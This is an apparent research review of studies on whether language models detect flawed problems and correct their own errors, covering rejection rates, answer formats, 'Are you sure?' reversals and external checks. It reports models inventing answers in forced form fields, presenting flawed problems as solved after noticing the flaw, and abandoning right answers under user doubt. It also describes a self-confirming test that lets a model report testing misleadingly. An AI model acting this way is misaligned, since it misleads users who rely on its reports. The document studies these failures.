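A model's rejection rate is less stable than its score on valid problems. Yang and Wang ran Opus 5 three times on the 30 flawed problems, and it rejected 23, 26 and 29. About a day later they ran the same prompts again, and it rejected 12. It still solved 28 of the 30 valid problems, compared with 29 in its first run. The model's name and the software used to access it had not changed. Yang and Wang can't tell whether Anthropic had altered the model behind that name or whether its behavior varies more than the first three runs showed.

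Other models were steadier. Sonnet 5.5 rejected 28, 29 and 28 in its first three runs and 27 in the new one. Opus 4.8 went from 7 to 9, and Opus 5's large lead over it almost disappeared.

This also affects the study's main result, 12 misses in 90, which comes from the first run of each model. In the new collection, Opus 5 alone missed 18 of 30, and nobody coded those replies, so it is unknown whether they stated the flaw. The first run shows that recent models can recognize a flaw and still report the problem as solved, but it does not reliably show how often they do so. A user who tests a model once and finds that it objects reliably has learned little about how it will behave the next day.

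### The form of the answer

Yang and Wang also used the new collection to test the status field. In one version of the prompt, they replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked the model to choose a type of defect from a list and give a reason. They did not add an instruction to check the problem. The table shows the four models' results with the original field and the new one. The last column counts the pairs in which a model solved the valid problem and rejected its twin.

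| Model (pairs) | Flawed problems rejected | Valid problems solved | False alarms | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 (30) | 12 → 30 | 28 → 30 | 0 → 0 | 12 → 30 |
| Opus 4.8 (30) | 9 → 30 | 24 → 19 | 0 → 2 | 8 → 19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 (30) | 27 → 30 | 29 → 25 | 1 → 0 | 26 → 25 |
| Sonnet 5 (16) | 0 → 15 | 11 → 7 | 0 → 2 | 0 → 7 |

The increase in rejections was statistically significant for every model except Sonnet 5.5, which had little room to improve. The wording may partly explain the increase, since a model that has corrected a problem and found an answer might treat "cannot solve" as false, while "flawed" describes the problem rather than the model's ability. But the new field probably also prompted models to look for flaws, because its choices included missing, contradictory and physically impossible data. In the first collection, Opus 4.8 had not stated most of the flaws it missed,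 yet it rejected all 30 with the new field.

Three of the four models solved fewer valid problems with the new field. False alarms explain little of this drop. Sonnet 5.5 raised no false alarms but still solved four fewer problems, so it must have given wrong or incomplete answers to problems it had accepted as valid. Each figure comes from a single run, so some of the drop could be due to chance.

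Asking for a check had about the same effect as changing the field. On nine of the pairs, five Anthropic models rejected 18 of 45 flawed problems with the original prompt, 43 with an added instruction to check the problem first, 43 with the "flawed" field and 44 with both. The runs were done at different times, so the comparison is only approximate. When all 14 models received both changes, every model that had missed a flaw on these pairs rejected more flawed problems, but five models raised more false alarms. GPT-5.5 had already rejected all nine flawed problems, and the number of pairs it got fully right fell from seven to four.

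The format of an answer matters outside engineering too. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) showed 13 models a social media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but none of the text of the replies, and asked how people had reacted. When GPT-5.5 answered in free prose, it invented a reaction in 1 of 40 trials. When it had to fill in a form with a required field for the public mood, it invented one in all 40, but it never did so when the form also offered "insufficient evidence" as an option.

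In a similar test with customer support calls that nobody had transcribed, GPT-5.5 had to select the customer's mood from a list, and it selected one in all 20 trials. In a text field for a quotation, it wrote each time that no quotation was available. Usman concludes that models invent answers mostly in fields that leave no room to express doubt. A spreadsheet cell that accepts only a number seems to be such a field, although he did not test one. But all nine open models in the test still invented a reaction in at least 60% of trials when they could choose "insufficient evidence" instead.

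Giving a model the option to abstain can also make it abstain when it could have answered correctly. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) added the option "Unknown" to true-or-false logic questions that all had a definite answer. The accuracy of three small, cheap models fell by 19.8 percentage points on average. Replacing "Unknown" with a random word such as "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect, and one model's output described the word as a placeholder for uncertainty. The option made little difference on questions with four possible answers.

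Ling and colleagues argue that the models were declining questions they could answer. When the researchers removed the option to decline and asked those questions again, the models got about 66% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They would score roughly the same if they knew a third of the answers and guessed the rest. Many of the abstentions may therefore have been justified, and a user who prefers no answer to a guess might welcome them.

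### Flaws that supply a usable number

The flaws in the mechanics problems contradict something the model can calculate, but many wrong inputs contradict nothing and just provide a number to work with. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) tested whether models are less likely to question such an input. It took school mathematics problems and added to each question a statement that the problem did not support. One question asked for a total in dollars, though the problem gave no price. The added statement was either that Jones was born in Ohio or that Jones sells each item for $3. Given the birthplace, the model replied that it had no financial information and could not determine the total, but given the invented price, it multiplied 14 by $3 and answered $42 without comment.

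Madiraju tested four open models with 2 to 26 billion parameters on 150 problems per condition. When the unsupported statement supplied a usable number, the models still flagged most questions as unanswerable, but 8 to 30 percentage points less often than when it didn't. For the largest model, the rate fell from 91% to 79% when the statement was about a person named in the problem.

Madiraju notes that accepting the price can be legitimate. A user who writes "given that Jones sells each of them for $3" may be supplying a fact or asking a hypothetical question, and the prompt didn't tell the model to accept only facts from the original problem. The experiment therefore shows that whether models object depends on whether they have a number to calculate with, not that they fail at a check they were supposed to make. This dependence is more worrying when the number comes from a document or another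 program than when the user has chosen it.

Another test avoids this ambiguity by using values that were definitely wrong. Madiraju altered one intermediate result in a chain of reasoning and compared the effect with that of deleting it. The model flagged the altered value only 34% of the time, although it could have checked the value against the problem. When the altered result came late in the reasoning, the model reached the right answer in 35% of cases, compared with 98% when the result was missing. The model had to recalculate a missing result but could continue from a wrong one. He ran this test only on Gemma-4-E2B, the smallest of the four models.

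He also had the models judge worked solutions from which he had removed a required step, and they accepted 78% to 99% of them. Accepting such a solution can be reasonable, because he had asked whether the answer followed, and a model may be able to fill in the missing step. One of the models also answered "valid" for nearly everything. The largest model was better at detecting additions. It rejected 29% of solutions containing an invented fact and 2% of intact ones.

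Finally, Madiraju tried a warning prompt under which the model had to label each question ANSWER, ASK or REJECT before responding. Accuracy on answerable questions fell from 61% to 39%, and the share of contradictory questions correctly rejected fell from 30% to 5%. The prompts in the mechanics study, by contrast, improved results on flawed problems. Model size is one likely reason for the difference, since Madiraju again used only the smallest model. Another may be that his model had to give its verdict before it had calculated anything that could conflict with the question, while in the mechanics study the status came at the end.

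Madiraju's results all come from models far less capable than those in the table of 14, and his two larger models flagged more of the invented numbers than the smallest did. He scored replies by searching for set phrases and checked only 40 by hand. In doing so, he found that his first scoring rule had missed many answers, particularly where the statement supplied a usable number. Correcting the rule made the effect larger, but 40 replies are too few to rule out other errors.

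### From flawed inputs to a model's own errors

In their first runs, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 recognized all 90 flaws, if the AI raters are right. This is good evidence that current models compare their results with the figures in a problem, even when nobody asks them to, but weaker evidence that they will catch their own mistakes. In the beam problem, the models correctly calculated a rise of 3.49 mm, which the gauge reading did not match. When a model's own calculation is wrong, it needs some other figure to compare the result with.

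Some problems contain such a figure, and the same comparison can then expose the model's own error. The valid version of the beam problem happens to test this, because its gauge shows the true rise of the left end. Haiku 4.5 gave the right rise in five of six such problems, but in none of five similar problems without a gauge. It most likely copied the reading. If so, the rest of its answers should have looked inconsistent with that figure, but it got none of the six problems fully right and rejected none of them. Opus 4.8 may have made better use of the gauge. It solved four of the six problems completely, compared with two of the five without a gauge. These counts are far too small to show whether the gauge helped it catch errors.

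A model's own error also produces a usable number. A synergy of −40 or +60 can go straight into the next step of a valuation, as the altered intermediate results did in Madiraju's test. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* found something similar when it gave models a partial solution containing a wrong step and asked them to finish it. The models objected to this kind of flaw less often than to the other three it tested. Current models do much better when asked to look for the error. In a separate test by Yang and Wang, 12 of 13 models found at least 19 of 21 errors planted in worked solutions. However, those were other people's solutions, and the task was to criticize them.

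Users usually want a model to correct its own errors quietly, although a quiet correction hides a problem when the input was wrong. If the model fixes the number after making an error, recognizing the error matters more than the status at the end of the reply. The rejection counts may therefore understate how well a model would handle its own mistakes once it noticed them.

The results on planted impossibilities could easily overstate how often a model would notice its own errors. Every flaw in the 30 pairs makes the described situation impossible, but the models' own errors often produce possible results. Seven of Sonnet 5's wrong answers to a separate set of valid problems matched textbook shortcuts that don't apply in those cases. Such an answer, like the synergy of +60, could easily pass a sense check. Yang and Wang planned to ask the models to correct their own answers but did not run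 that part of the study.

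## Experiments in which models re-examine their own answers

Researchers have been asking models to review and correct their own answers since at least 2023. Most of these experiments test intrinsic self-correction, where a model revises its answer using only its own judgement, without new information from a tool, a document or another model.

Several early studies reported that models solved more problems after reviewing their own work. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that two of these studies had used the answer key to decide when to stop revising. Models therefore got another try only when their answer was wrong, and had no chance to change a right one. Huang and colleagues ran the procedure on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with the answer key and then without it. Without the key, the models reviewed every answer and decided whether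 to keep it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on school mathematics and on multiple-choice commonsense questions.

| Model and test | First answer | Revised with the key | One review without the key | Two reviews without the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, commonsense | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
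| GPT-4, commonsense | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

Without the answer key, every score fell below that of the first answers. GPT-4's score also fell on 100 questions that require combining facts from several documents, from 49% to 43% after two reviews without the key. With the key, it rose to 59%.

Much of the apparent improvement may have come from the answer key. The commonsense questions have five options, so a model that picked at random among the options it hadn't tried would fix half of its wrong answers in two more attempts. That would raise accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to GPT-3.5's 89.7%.

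Huang and colleagues tried three differently worded review prompts on GPT-4-Turbo, and none improved its accuracy in mathematics, which was 91.5% before review and between 88% and 91% after one review. They conclude that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct. They suggest that the wrong options on the commonsense questions often look relevant, and that a request for a review makes the model more likely to choose one of them.

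### The arithmetic of revision

A review can fix wrong answers and spoil right ones, and accuracy rises only if it fixes more than it spoils. Suppose a model gets a share *a* of its answers right, then fixes a share *f* of the wrong ones and spoils a share *s* of the right ones. Its accuracy after the review is

*a* × (1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*) × *f*

which is higher than *a* only when (1 − *a*) × *f* is greater than *a* × *s*.

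If a model values 100 mergers and gets 80 right, a review that fixes 30% of the wrong valuations and spoils 10% of the right ones will fix 6 and spoil 8, leaving 78 right. If the model had started with 40 right, the same rates would fix 18 and spoil 4, leaving 54 right. A model that starts at 95% accuracy must fix wrong answers at more than 19 times the rate at which it spoils right ones for the review to improve its accuracy.

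A rise in accuracy doesn't prove that a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) collected 320,000 attempts at mathematics problems from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, then had it try again with a cue that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." Accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second attempts corrected about 23% of the wrong answers (50,574) and spoiled about 23% of the right ones (23,500). Accuracy rose because the model had started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At those rates, a model that started at 80% accuracy would drop to about 66%.

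When stronger models re-examine their answers, the number of right answers they spoil can matter far more than the number of wrong ones they fix. *Certainty robustness* (2026) questioned models' answers without saying the answers were wrong. Gemini 3 Pro fixed 7 answers and spoiled 2, so its total of correct answers rose from 169 to 174. Another model fixed 6 but spoiled 72, and its total fell from 133 to 67.

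### Right answers abandoned under doubt

A user who finds a synergy of 120 surprisingly high might well ask the model "Are you sure?" In *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models 3,270 yes-or-no questions, then asked "Are you sure?" and told them "Think and answer again". They reported each model's accuracy before and after, and the share of right answers it changed. Changing a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question makes it right, so the share of wrong answers fixed (last column) can be calculated from the other three figures.

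| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Right answers overturned | Wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 74.6% | 62.5% | 34.0% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 84.1% | 79.2% | 11.3% | 29% |
| o1-preview | 83.6% | 78.7% | 13.2% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78.2% | 69.0% | 28.5% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.7% | 78.1% | 7.9% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 49.2% | 58.8% | 67% |

All six models lost accuracy when they re-examined their answers, though each changed a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones. Llama-3.1-8B changed most answers of both kinds, at nearly the same rate. GPT-4o was more selective. About a third of the answers it changed had been wrong, compared with 16% of all its original answers. A changed answer is therefore a reason to check the result by other means, but not to trust the new answer, since about two thirds of GPT-4o's changes made a right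 answer wrong.

Models may reverse their answers partly because they treat "Are you sure?" as a statement that they are wrong. Zhang and colleagues tracked how strongly Llama-3-8B leaned towards the correct answer at each of its layers, and found very similar patterns after "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong." Over ten rounds of being asked whether it was sure, GPT-3.5-turbo changed its answer more than six times on 81.3% of the questions.

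Performance also fell on longer tasks. When GPT-4o was prompted to review its work, the share of programming problems it solved fell from 79.4% to 72.6%. In a text simulation where the model had to reach a goal through a series of actions, its success rate fell from 35.1% to 14.2%. In failed attempts at such tasks, the models wrote many more lines of thinking than in successful ones, and sometimes never took the next action.

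Omni Calculator, a company that runs online calculators, reports a much higher reversal rate for calculations. In Entrepreneur's *The Test Every Business Should Run Before Letting AI Calculate Prices*, a contributor from the company describes the third round of its benchmark, which tested the free versions of several chatbots. ChatGPT 5.3 answered 48.4% of the questions correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 53.2%. When a user asked "Are you sure?", the two chatbots changed a correct answer to a wrong one 60% to 65% of the time.

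This result needs independent confirmation. The article promotes Omni Calculator's own competing product, a tool for building calculators. It does not report the number of questions or the share of wrong answers that the chatbots corrected when challenged. Without that share, readers cannot tell whether the chatbots ended up less accurate overall. The rate at which they gave up right answers is similar to that of Llama-3.1-8B in the table and far above that of Gemini 3 Pro, which gave up 2 of 169.

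The length of the reply may explain some of these differences. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) tested models with at most 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. When the models had no room to finish their reasoning, they had a single tendency to change answers, so suppressing giving in also suppressed corrections. When they had enough room, the two behaviours separated, and in most settings corrections became the larger effect. Telling a model to stand firm did little. For example, instructing Qwen3-4B not to change an answer without a reason lowered its rate of giving in only from 7.9% to 7.3% when its replies were short.

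Other comparisons show the same pattern. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026), eight of nine models that reason at length before answering were significantly more consistent than GPT-4o under repeated challenges. By contrast, when *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) challenged two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on trivia questions, the models replaced about 42% of their right answers with wrong ones and corrected about 13% of their wrong ones. At those rates, a challenge raises a model's accuracy only if it starts below about 24%. A user who doubts the 120 will probably learn more by asking the model to redo the full valuation than by asking whether it is sure.

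### The blind spot for a model's own errors

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models correct an error while they are still writing their reply. Tsui put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, as if the model had just written it, and let the model continue. In one example, the planted error was 3 as the sum of 1 and 1. The model objected and gave 2 when the error was in the user's message, but ended its reply without a correction when the error was in its own reply.

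Tsui ran this test on 14 open models without reasoning training. The errors ranged from trivial ones like this to faulty steps in long mathematical solutions. He measured the gap as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's reply) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

For instance, a model that reaches the right answer after 80% of the user's errors and after 28.4% of its own has a blind spot of 64.5%. The average blind spot over the 14 models was also 64.5%. Two commercial models had smaller blind spots, 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

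Because the errors were identical, a lack of knowledge can't explain the gap. Adding the word "Wait" after the error in the model's reply reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so the models could often correct the error once something prompted them to.

Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples that models learn from after pretraining. He counted words that tend to introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on". In five ordinary training sets, at least three quarters of the examples contained none. People who write example answers usually give a clean solution rather than making a mistake and correcting it. In two large sets of text written by reasoning models, the median example contained 30 such words in one set and 170 in the other. To test his explanation, Tsui trained a model on 5,306 examples in which errors are corrected, which reduced the blind spot by 76.0%.

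Tsui acknowledges that the test can't separate the effect of an error's apparent author from the effect of its position in the conversation, because moving the error changes both. The model has to start a new reply after an error in the user's message, but an error in its own reply can come at a point where the reply already looks complete. The failure may have less to do with whose error it is than with the model having no reason to continue writing.

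The 64.5% is also weak evidence of how many natural errors a model could catch. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as someone else's. The models then caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to recognize most of the rest. Adding "Wait" would probably help less with natural errors than with planted ones. It could also make right answers wrong, a risk this benchmark doesn't measure. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro used a similar cue, 23% of right answers became wrong.

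### Detecting, locating and correcting

In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) tried to measure separately how well models detect, locate and correct their own errors, to find out where self-correction fails. Li gave three models 500 of the more complex problems from a set of school mathematics problems and collected their wrong solutions. The first test asked each model whether its solution was correct, and the second asked it to check and correct the solution. The third repeated the second with a hint about where the error was, taken from the model's own attempt to locate it. The final test allowed the model up to three rounds of checking and solving again.

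| Model | Accuracy | Errors | Detected | Corrected | Corrected with hint | Corrected within three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% | 20.0% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66.4% | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 15.5% | 67.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 12.8% | 60.8% |

Li points out that the strongest model fixed the smallest share of its errors (the "Corrected" column). He attributes this to stronger models making fewer but deeper errors. In the merger, miscalculating 770 − 650 would be a shallow error that a second look should catch, while comparing an equity value with an enterprise value is a mistake in the set-up. According to the models' own labels, 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation errors, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's.

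The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. DeepSeek's 16.7% is 5 corrections out of 30, and three more would have matched GPT-3.5. The confidence intervals for the three models overlap, and no human checked the error-type labels. All three models are several generations old. Li claims that hints hurt every model, but in his own figures DeepSeek corrected more errors with hints (8) than without them (5).

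There is firmer evidence that a model can correct an error without detecting it. Claude 3 Haiku recognized only 15 of its 148 errors but corrected 43. Li suggests that it sometimes fixed an error by accident, because solving the problem again gave a different result. An accidental fix corrects the answer but produces no warning, so a user who had already used the old figure would not learn that it was wrong.

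Li tested only wrong solutions, so his figures don't establish whether a review would raise overall accuracy. GPT-3.5's high detection rate might come partly from a tendency to call solutions incorrect, which only a test on its correct solutions could reveal. The large gains over three rounds are uncertain for the same reason. Claude 3 Haiku fixed 90 errors in those rounds, but it had also solved 352 problems correctly, and the gain would disappear if the same procedure made just over a quarter of those answers wrong.

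### Unprompted checking in reasoning models

Reasoning models go back over their work without being asked, and their written reasoning is full of remarks such as "let me check". Developers train many of these models by reinforcement learning. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that some models already check and backtrack before this training, and that those models gain more from it. The survey also notes a dispute over whether such reflection improves answers or is mostly superficial.

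Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, measured how often models find anything wrong when they check their own reasoning. They used GPT-5 to label each step in the reasoning of four open models on mathematics problems. Reflective steps often made up about a third or more of the total. In Qwen3-8B, 40% to 58% of these steps rechecked an earlier result, and about 85% to 95% of the rechecks confirmed it. Reflection was most frequent on the easiest of the four problem sets, so the models were not concentrating their checks where errors were most likely.

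In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied what reasoning models do after reaching a first answer. They compared successive answers within 3,427 pieces of reasoning from each of eight models. More than 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged, and mostly under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the total but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

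If 90% of the results are right, a perfect checker will confirm 90% of them, so a high rate of confirmation is not a failure in itself. The number of wrong answers that remain uncorrected matters more for a sense check, and Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) give figures for this in *FoE*. They compared the first full solution in a model's reasoning with the alternative solutions that followed. The later solutions corrected only 5% to 8% of the wrong first ones on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, depending on the model, and 1% to 4% on graduate-level science questions.

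Jiang and colleagues also found that, for every model they tested, later solutions changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The gap was smallest for Qwen3-32B on AIME 2025, where 13.0% of cases went from right to wrong and 7.1% from wrong to right, leaving out those that were right throughout. This is hard to reconcile with the small gains that Kang and colleagues report. Both teams tested Qwen3-8B and used AIME 2025, so different models or problems can't fully explain the discrepancy. The reason may be that Kang and colleagues scored the model's final answer, while Jiang and colleagues scored the later solutions, which a model can write down without adopting.

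The studies agree that most of a reasoning model's accuracy comes from its first attempt. Training on solutions that include reflection may improve that attempt. Kang and colleagues trained two smaller models on solutions cut off after either the first or the sixth appearance of the answer, keeping the total amount of text the same. The later cutoff, which left more reflection in the solutions, raised accuracy by about 4 points. Almost all of the gain came from better first answers, and better correction added only 0.3 points.

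*The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) argues that we should expect this from imitation. It proposes that a model learns phrases such as "Let me recheck" by copying worked examples, but learns to change wrong answers and keep right ones only through reinforcement learning. Tsui's training experiment is evidence against such a sharp division, because 5,306 examples were enough to make a model correct many planted errors. Among the eight models Kang and colleagues studied, those trained by reinforcement learning also mostly confirmed their first answers.

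When a model does change strategy partway through its reasoning, it is often less likely to reach the right answer. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro searched for such changes in attempts at mathematics problems. In their 1.5-billion-parameter model, 2.6% of attempts included one, and 14% of those attempts succeeded, compared with 33% of the others. Models may change strategy more often on hard problems, and comparing attempts at the same problem reduced the gap from 18 percentage points to about 8. The remaining gap doesn't prove that changing strategy does harm, because a model may do so only after the attempt has already gone wrong.

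Models have a better record of making smaller corrections as they work. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) mapped how each step depends on earlier ones in 1,260 pieces of reasoning from five models, three of them reasoning models. In one example, a model adding up the mass of a chemical group wrote 16 + 13 = 31, then wrote "Wait", went back to the calculation and got 16 + 29 = 45, which is correct. Models checked steps in this way about 19 times per piece of reasoning and checked a final answer about 6 times.

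In Lee and colleagues' study, an AI judge rated as correct 64% of the steps that models explicitly replaced and 84% of the replacements. These results don't contradict the high confirmation rates in the other studies, because they cover only cases in which the model changed something. The study also found that about 80% of the wrong steps in reasoning models did not feed into any final answer, often because the model had dropped that line of work, and only 14% led to a wrong final answer.

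The doubts models express while reasoning also help predict which steps are wrong. On mathematics and science problems, the judge rated 78.1% of steps correct when the model had commented on them favourably, 66.2% when it had sounded unsure and 45.6% when it had been negative. Negative comments were therefore right slightly more often than not. However, they appear in the model's reasoning, which a user may never see.

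## Experiments that give the checker new information

A model that rereads its own valuation has no new information. A check is stronger when it adds evidence that doesn't depend on the same mistake, such as a source document, a program's output or a calculation by a different method. In the merger example, a different method would be to value the savings directly.

The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) lists the outside sources of information that researchers had tried, including programs that run code, proof assistants, search engines and stronger models. It also lists answer keys, which produced much of the apparent gain in the early studies of self-correction.

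### Intrinsic, external and trained correction

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 correction methods in a benchmark called CorrectBench. Besides intrinsic methods, it covered external methods, which add tools such as a search engine, and fine-tuned methods, which use a model trained to correct itself. The table shows how intrinsic and external methods changed accuracy, in percentage points, compared with a direct answer. The figures are averages over several models, the newest from early 2025. The costs come from a separate run on 150 mathematics problems.

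| Method | Outside tools | Graduate-level science | Harder mathematics | Tokens per problem | Calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | No | 18.6% correct | 75.1% correct | 791 | 1 |
| Step-by-step prompt | No | −2.0 | −2.5 | 1,804 | 1 |
| RCI | No | +1.4 | −0.2 | 1,780 | 1.2 |
| CoVe | No | +18.9 | +4.2 | 2,019 | 1 |
| Self-Refine | No | +22.1 | +6.7 | not reported | not reported |
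| Reflexion without tools | No | +0.7 | −10.1 | 1,460 | 3.5 |
| Reflexion with tools | Yes | +8.3 | +6.2 | 1,712 | 4 |
| RARR | Yes | +18.3 | +7.7 | 533 | 2 |
| RATT | Yes | +7.3 | +5.6 | 2,185 | 3 |

The most direct evidence that outside information helps comes from comparing Reflexion with and without tools. On harder mathematics, Reflexion lowered scores by 10.1 points without tools and raised them by 6.2 with tools. But the method was designed for tools, and Tie and colleagues think that removing them left weaker models stuck on wrong answers. The difference was much smaller in the cost run, where the two versions scored 72.8% and 74.5%.

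CoVe and Self-Refine use no tools, yet they gained about as much as the external methods. This conflicts with the losses that Huang and colleagues found when models reviewed their own answers. Part of the gain in science may come from repairing unusable answers, since only 18.6% of the direct answers were correct, while guessing would get 25% on these questions in their usual four-option form.

Tie and colleagues call the step-by-step prompt competitive in accuracy and efficiency. Their results give this limited support, since the prompt scored below the direct answer on five of the seven question sets. In the run that measured tokens and calls, it raised accuracy from 68.5% to 69.5% and used more than twice as many tokens. RARR, which looks up evidence and revises the answer, reached 76.3% with fewer tokens than the direct answer but one more call. RATT was the most accurate, at 78.7%, and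 used the most tokens.

External evidence also seems to make revision safer. On three of the harder sets, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with CoVe corrected 40.8% of its wrong answers and made 7.5% of its right ones wrong. With RARR, the figures were 47.1% and 4.5%. At these rates, CoVe raises accuracy only if the model's initial accuracy is below about 84%, and RARR only if it is below about 91%.

The results for fine-tuned methods are harder to interpret because Tie and colleagues used the same baseline for four different models. On school mathematics, the baseline scored 56.8%, SuperCorrect scored 84.3% and DCoT scored 41.2%. SuperCorrect ran on a model already specialized in mathematics, so its lead may have little to do with its training in self-correction.

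### Checks that a program runs

A model that writes its calculation as code doesn't have to do the arithmetic itself. It can also add assertions, which are lines that stop the program if a condition is false. For example, an assertion that regional sales add up to the stated total will fail if the regions are 40, 35 and 30 and the total is 115. Assertions can also catch a probability of 1.3 or a negative share price. The model doesn't have to notice these errors, but it must have thought of the conditions beforehand.

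Running code does not reveal a wrong definition or formula if the program applies it correctly. A test can reveal such an error only if its expected result comes from a source other than the reasoning behind the code. Suppose the model repeats the merger mistake in a function that takes the merged firm's value and subtracts its net debt and the two firms' separate values. With a net debt of 60, the function returns 770 − 60 − 650 = 60. The model then works out the expected result by the same reasoning and writes a test that requires the function to return 60. The test passes despite the mistake, and the model can truthfully report that it tested its code. The table compares this test with three others.

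| Test | Required result | Function returns | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value from the same formula | 60 | 60 | Passes |
| Synergy must be positive | Above 0 | 60 | Passes |
| Synergy must equal the value of the savings | 120 | 60 | Fails |
| With no savings, the merged firm is worth 650 and synergy is zero | 0 | −60 | Fails |

The last two tests work because they are based on what synergy means, not on the function's own formula. A model that misinterprets synergy may not generate them, so the user may need to supply the expected result or the rule behind it.

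Tests written by a model can also be wrong. In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (2025), models checked programs with their own tests. On two sets of basic problems, these tests failed correct programs more often than they caught wrong ones, probably because most programs for basic problems are correct, so even a small share of faulty tests produces many false alarms. A model that trusts a faulty test may break a working program.

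How much running code helps depends on which errors remain. Tie and colleagues sorted the failures of correction methods on science and mathematics questions. Faulty computation accounted for only 3.5% of them, and errors in reasoning steps, such as a misapplied formula, for 32.9%. The proportions may differ in spreadsheets, but they suggest that exact arithmetic alone would leave most errors in place.

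### Agreement between repeated runs

The model can also get new information by redoing the whole calculation without being shown its first answer. If the two answers disagree, at least one is wrong. If they agree, a random slip is unlikely, but both may rest on the same misconception.

Suppose a model values 100 mergers. In 10 of them, it always confuses enterprise value with equity value. Each time it values one of the other 90, it has a 10% chance of making a slip that gives a random wrong number. If it values every merger twice, about 73 pairs of results will agree on the right value, 17 will disagree, and 10 will agree on a wrong value. The second run exposes nearly all the slips but none of the confusions, which further runs would not expose either.

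*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun et al., 2025) measured this limit on science and trivia questions. It compared each answer with 15 others from the same model and called an error self-consistent if all 16 had the same meaning. A detector based on how much the answers varied had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for other errors, but only 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones. The definition nearly guarantees these low scores, because a self-consistent error varies no more than a correct answer does.

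Across nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between runs became much rarer as size increased, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. Repeated runs may therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining errors as models improve.

Tan and colleagues also tested other ways to detect self-consistent errors. Asking the model whether its answer was true gave an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.75, and a probe trained on its hidden states reached 0.75 to 0.86. Adding hidden states from a second model that had read the same answer improved the probe in every comparison, to an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93. The second model's hidden states evidently contained information that the first model's lacked.

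Recalculating by a different method can also expose a repeated error. Valuing the savings directly skips the step where the debt entered the merger calculation, so it would catch the ten confusions that repeating the calculation missed, but not a wrong savings figure, which both methods use.

### Fresh contexts and leniency

In Tsui's experiments, models corrected an error more often when it appeared in the user's message than in their own reply. A user can take advantage of this difference by pasting the finished work into a new conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models distinguished their own correct code from their incorrect code with an AUROC of 0.99 in a fresh context, but only 0.89 to 0.92 in the conversation that had produced the code.

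A fresh context helped less when the task was to find specific errors. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 items (code, tutorials and presentation scripts). Five errors were then planted in each, and the same model reviewed them in four ways.

| Review by the same model | Errors found | Findings that matched a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Once, in the same session | 28.3% | 26.2% |
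| Twice, in the same session | 22.7% | 21.0% |
| Once, in a fresh session with the original request and the finished work | 21.8% | 27.4% |
| Once, in a fresh session with only the finished work | 27.1% | 31.5% |

On a score that combines the two columns, a fresh review of only the finished work did significantly better than reviewing twice in the same session. It also scored higher than the other two kinds of review, but not significantly. Song originally claimed an advantage over all three, then narrowed the claim after finding that he couldn't verify that one run's records were unedited model output. The experiment is small enough that it could have missed a modest benefit. The true precision is also uncertain, because reviewers got no credit for finding real errors that nobody had planted.

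A model may review its own work poorly because it favours that work, or because it can't judge anyone's answer to a problem it couldn't solve. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) separates the two explanations. It takes cases where a model had compared its own inferior answer with a better one, and replaces the model's answer with an inferior answer from another model.

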